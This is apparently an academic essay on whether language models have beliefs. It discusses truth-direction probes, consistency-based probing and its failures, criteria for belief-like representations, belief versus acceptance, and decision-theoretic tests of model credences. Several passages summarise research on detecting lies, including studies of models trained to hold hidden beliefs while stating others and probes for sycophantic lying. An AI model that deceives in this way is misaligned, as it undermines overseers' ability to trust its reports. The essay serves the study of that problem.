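Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models use two directions, which together span a truth subspace. As Friedman and Duede describe the proposal, one direction tracks truth in general, and the other is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, let v be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let w be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The amount of the general direction is v, and the amount of the polarity-sensitive direction is vw:

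| Statement | General (v) | Polarity-sensitive (vw) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't distinguish the two directions. If the probe weights them equally, it classifies every affirmative statement correctly but performs at chance on negated ones, which is roughly what Levinstein and Herrmann found. If it uses only the polarity-sensitive direction, it misclassifies every negated statement.

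*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this second kind of failure. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on these from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10, they systematically classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

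The polarity-sensitive direction is positive when Paris and the country belong together, whatever the sentence says about them. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a feature that would behave this way. A researcher who found the direction in an early layer and called it "true" could discover the mistake by testing a few sentences containing "not".

### What researchers have found since

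In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) demonstrate one way that training to predict text could lead a model to track truth. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so tracking whether the text so far was true helped the model predict what came next. The model memorized individual facts within a few steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction in its internal representations. Experiments on ordinary language models supported the same explanation.

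On a teleological theory, this history would give the direction a function, and so a content. But the content could be "this text is reliable" instead of "this statement is true", because the two are correlated in the training data. Testing the direction on a true sentence in an otherwise false passage would help to show which content it has.

There may also be no single truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind usually worked on others but failed on some, including sycophantic lies. Some directions were general, some worked in a few domains, and some worked in only one. Training a model to be a chatbot moved its representation of sycophantic lying further from the others.

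Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticize the assumptions behind existing probes and propose one with more than two classes. The additional classes are useful because a probe limited to "true" and "false" must classify "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" as one or the other, though the model presumably has no belief about it.

The hardest test is a model that believes one thing and says another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to do this, after checking the models' hidden beliefs against their written reasoning and their behavior on other tasks. Detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A separate AI system, which read the models' reasoning, did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because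 Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Why consistency does not single out belief

Burns and colleagues hoped to find beliefs by their logic. They turned each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They subtracted the average activity for each answer, so that the probe could not simply read the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), and training makes the following loss as small as possible:

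loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the second term penalizes indecision. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

But nothing in the loss depends on whether cats are mammals. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as having an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

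[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

because the first bracket cancels and either h or 1 − h is always zero. A probe that counts letters is therefore as consistent as one that detects beliefs.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this general result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, one can turn any probe into a probe for any other yes-or-no property without changing its loss, by replacing its output p with 1 − p on the questions where the two properties disagree.

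The theorems show that these probes are possible, but not that training will find them. Burns and colleagues used linear probes, which can read only a weighted sum of the activity. To detect whether a question has an even number of letters, a linear probe would have to score "Yes" above "No" when the number is even and below it when the number is odd. No weighted sum of evenness and the answer can do this, for the same reason that no weighted sum of a disc's color and the player to move gives "mine" in Othello. The probe can succeed only if the model's activity already combines the property with the answer. If models combined only truth with the answer in this way, the method would still work.

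Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models do this for other properties too. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes then identified the added word perfectly, while their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Which property a probe learned depended partly on the random numbers it started from.

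In a more realistic version, the prompt gave Alice's opinion of the review, positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict her opinion. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so it may have favored answering as she would. But when the prompt described Alice's general outlook instead of giving her opinion each time, nearly half of the probes still learned to predict her view on the texts that outlook concerned.

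Alice is a more serious problem than the banana because a sensible person's opinions are also consistent, so adding further rules of logic would exclude the banana but not Alice. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to also have difficulty separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know. The lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested on characters such as the flat-earther had the same problem.

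### Four criteria and their rivals

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein conclude that no single test is enough. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, extends to combinations such as "A and B", and survives rewording.
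- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

The more fully a representation meets each criterion, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The criteria should also rule out other labels for the representation, such as "widely believed" and "said by experts".

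Accuracy does little to exclude the possibility that a feature tracks popular or expert opinion rather than truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein recognize. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they know, and on those questions the truth, popular opinion and expert opinion nearly always agree. Common misconceptions are an exception, because a direction for "widely believed" should be active on them, while a direction for the model's own beliefs should not be if the model has learned that they are false. Expert opinion is harder to separate from the truth, because researchers usually rely on experts to find out what is true.

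Coherence counts against popular opinion in some cases. Suppose three people hold these views:

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority can accept A and accept B while rejecting "A and B", even when each person is consistent. A direction that represents "most people believe this" could therefore break the rules of logic where opinion is divided. It would rarely do so on settled facts, and the shared beliefs of experts who agree with one another would never do so.

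Uniformity is more helpful, because it gives researchers a reason to test private facts as well as public ones. Suppose a prompt says that Anna moved a key from the red box to the blue box while everyone else was out. Everyone else thinks the key is in the red box, and no expert has said anything about it. If the direction marks "The key is in the blue box" as true, neither "most people believe this" nor "experts say this" fits as a label for the direction.

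Another test is how the model uses the direction. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, it is raining and the model has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers change its belief that umbrellas keep people dry, it should recommend the newspaper. One could also ask the model to predict what most people would say about umbrellas in a poll. Changing the direction should change the model's advice if the direction represents the model's own belief, but only the prediction if it represents popular opinion.

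Together, the criteria can exclude both rivals, but only if researchers include cases in which the labels disagree. Testing for use is also difficult because researchers need to know a model's aims before they can say what changing a belief should do. True beliefs are useful for both informing and deceiving, but a model that aims to inform will say different things from one that aims to deceive.

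The criteria can also conflict. A general truth direction might be more uniform, while a narrower one is more accurate about medicine and affects medical advice more. Herrmann and Levinstein do not say how to weigh these advantages, and because they treat belief as a matter of degree, they may not need to. But a realist who thinks one of the two must be the model's belief will want a way to choose between them.

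Uniformity is also awkward for realists. Herrmann and Levinstein require it partly because researchers could not make practical use of a representation that took a different form for every subject. With better tools, they say, researchers might count a representation as uniform even if it moved between layers. Whether a state is belief-like then depends partly on what researchers can measure. This position is closer to Egan's view of labels than to the view that content belongs to the model.

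### Belief and acceptance

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria apply to a model at a single time and leave open how stable its beliefs should be. Friedman and Duede argue that stability is essential, because without it researchers cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. They follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom accepting something means treating it as settled enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defense lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent but refuse to lend that client money.

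An accepted proposition can also guide what someone does, fit with their other assumptions and apply across many subjects. Many internal states could therefore meet the criteria for both belief and acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell the two apart by how they change. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Researchers therefore have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the state changes. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are much too coarse for this, and that researchers should start from behavior in a wide range of contexts.

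Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which utensils to use. The models then debated the question, faced attempts to persuade them, or read about it. Afterwards, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. Such shifts matter to anyone who relies on a model in long conversations, whether or not the model has beliefs. They do not show that the models believed what they said, because although a change after reading may be a response to evidence, a change under pressure may be mere compliance.

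Friedman and Duede's argument works against probes tested in a single context, but it does not show that probes could never distinguish belief from acceptance. A researcher could give a model the same medical records twice, once for a quiz and once for a decision about treatment, and measure the activation along the same direction each time. If the activation changed with the patients' test results but not with the stakes, the direction would be a better candidate for belief than for acceptance. Friedman and Duede describe designing suitable data as a research task.

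Behavior is also ambiguous between belief and acceptance. Someone who is 90% sure that a frozen pond will hold may walk across it alone but refuse to let a child follow. They can be just as sure in both cases, because higher stakes are reason enough to act differently. Researchers can therefore use behavior to tell the two apart only if they know how the stakes should affect the actions of someone whose belief stays the same.

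### A behavioral test with one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use decision theory to work this out. They asked nine models whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and for each case they asked for three probability judgments and 13 decisions.

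Most of the decisions came in matching forms. For example, one prompt told the model to recommend a kidney test if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing a case was four times as bad as testing a healthy patient. A third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. If z is the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, the bet is worth taking when

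4z − (1 − z) > 0

which means that z is above 0.2. A model that has a degree of belief and follows its instructions should therefore switch at the same point in all three.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number z for each case lay behind all 16 answers. For each decision, they estimated numbers a and b, with b positive, such that

logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z). They inferred z from the probability judgments and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive success of an estimate based on all the other answers. A second hidden number for each case brought no detectable improvement.

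These results are impressive, and they would support ascribing at least what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs. They also bear on acceptance, though a good fit is not enough by itself. Suppose that higher stakes made a model treat the disease as more likely, adding an amount d to logit(z). Then

a + b · [logit(z) + d] = (a + bd) + b · logit(z)

so the shift would only change the estimate of a, and the predictions would be just as good. The better evidence is where the models switched from no to yes. The strongest model switched close to the points its instructions implied, which leaves little room for such a shift. Weaker models often wanted a higher probability before they would bet than before they would make the equivalent decision in another form.

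Smolin and Wilder also ask what has the belief. In each domain, they had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Some beliefs may therefore belong to a model in the middle of a particular conversation, and not exist until it has reasoned about the case.

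### What behavior alone leaves open

Relying on behavior brings back some of the indeterminacy that internal evidence was supposed to reduce. As with the safety warning, an interpreter can change the degrees of belief they ascribe to a model and adjust something else to match. For example, they can divide the odds of every degree of belief by four, so that 0.8 becomes 0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.2, and do the same to every threshold at which the model switches decisions. The model's decisions then stay the same. Smolin and Wilder avoid this by assuming that the probabilities a model states equal its degrees of belief on average. This assumption is reasonable, but it requires taking the model's "0.5" to mean 0.5, as an English speaker would.

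A good fit also doesn't show that a single state produced the answers. If 16 equally competent doctors each answered a different question about the same patients, one number for each patient might predict all their answers well because the doctors would be responding to the same symptoms, even though no single belief produced the answers. Smolin and Wilder's main experiment similarly asked the model each question separately. In their experiment with shared reasoning, answers usually predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning. This is some evidence for a single state, but the shared text might explain the improvement.

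Internal evidence could help with both problems. A researcher could look for a direction that predicts z, change it, and see whether all 16 answers shift together. Friedman and Duede favor combining internal methods with tests of behavior, and Smolin and Wilder say that researchers can use behavioral results to decide what to look for inside a model. If every answer shifted as expected from the new value of z, and the direction stayed the same when only the stakes changed, researchers would have a strong case for calling the direction the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease.

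Researchers might instead find that one direction controls the probabilities the model states and another controls whether it recommends a test. Both directions could be accurate, and they might nearly always agree in ordinary use. Researchers could describe exactly what each direction does and still have no good reason to identify one rather than the other as the model's belief.
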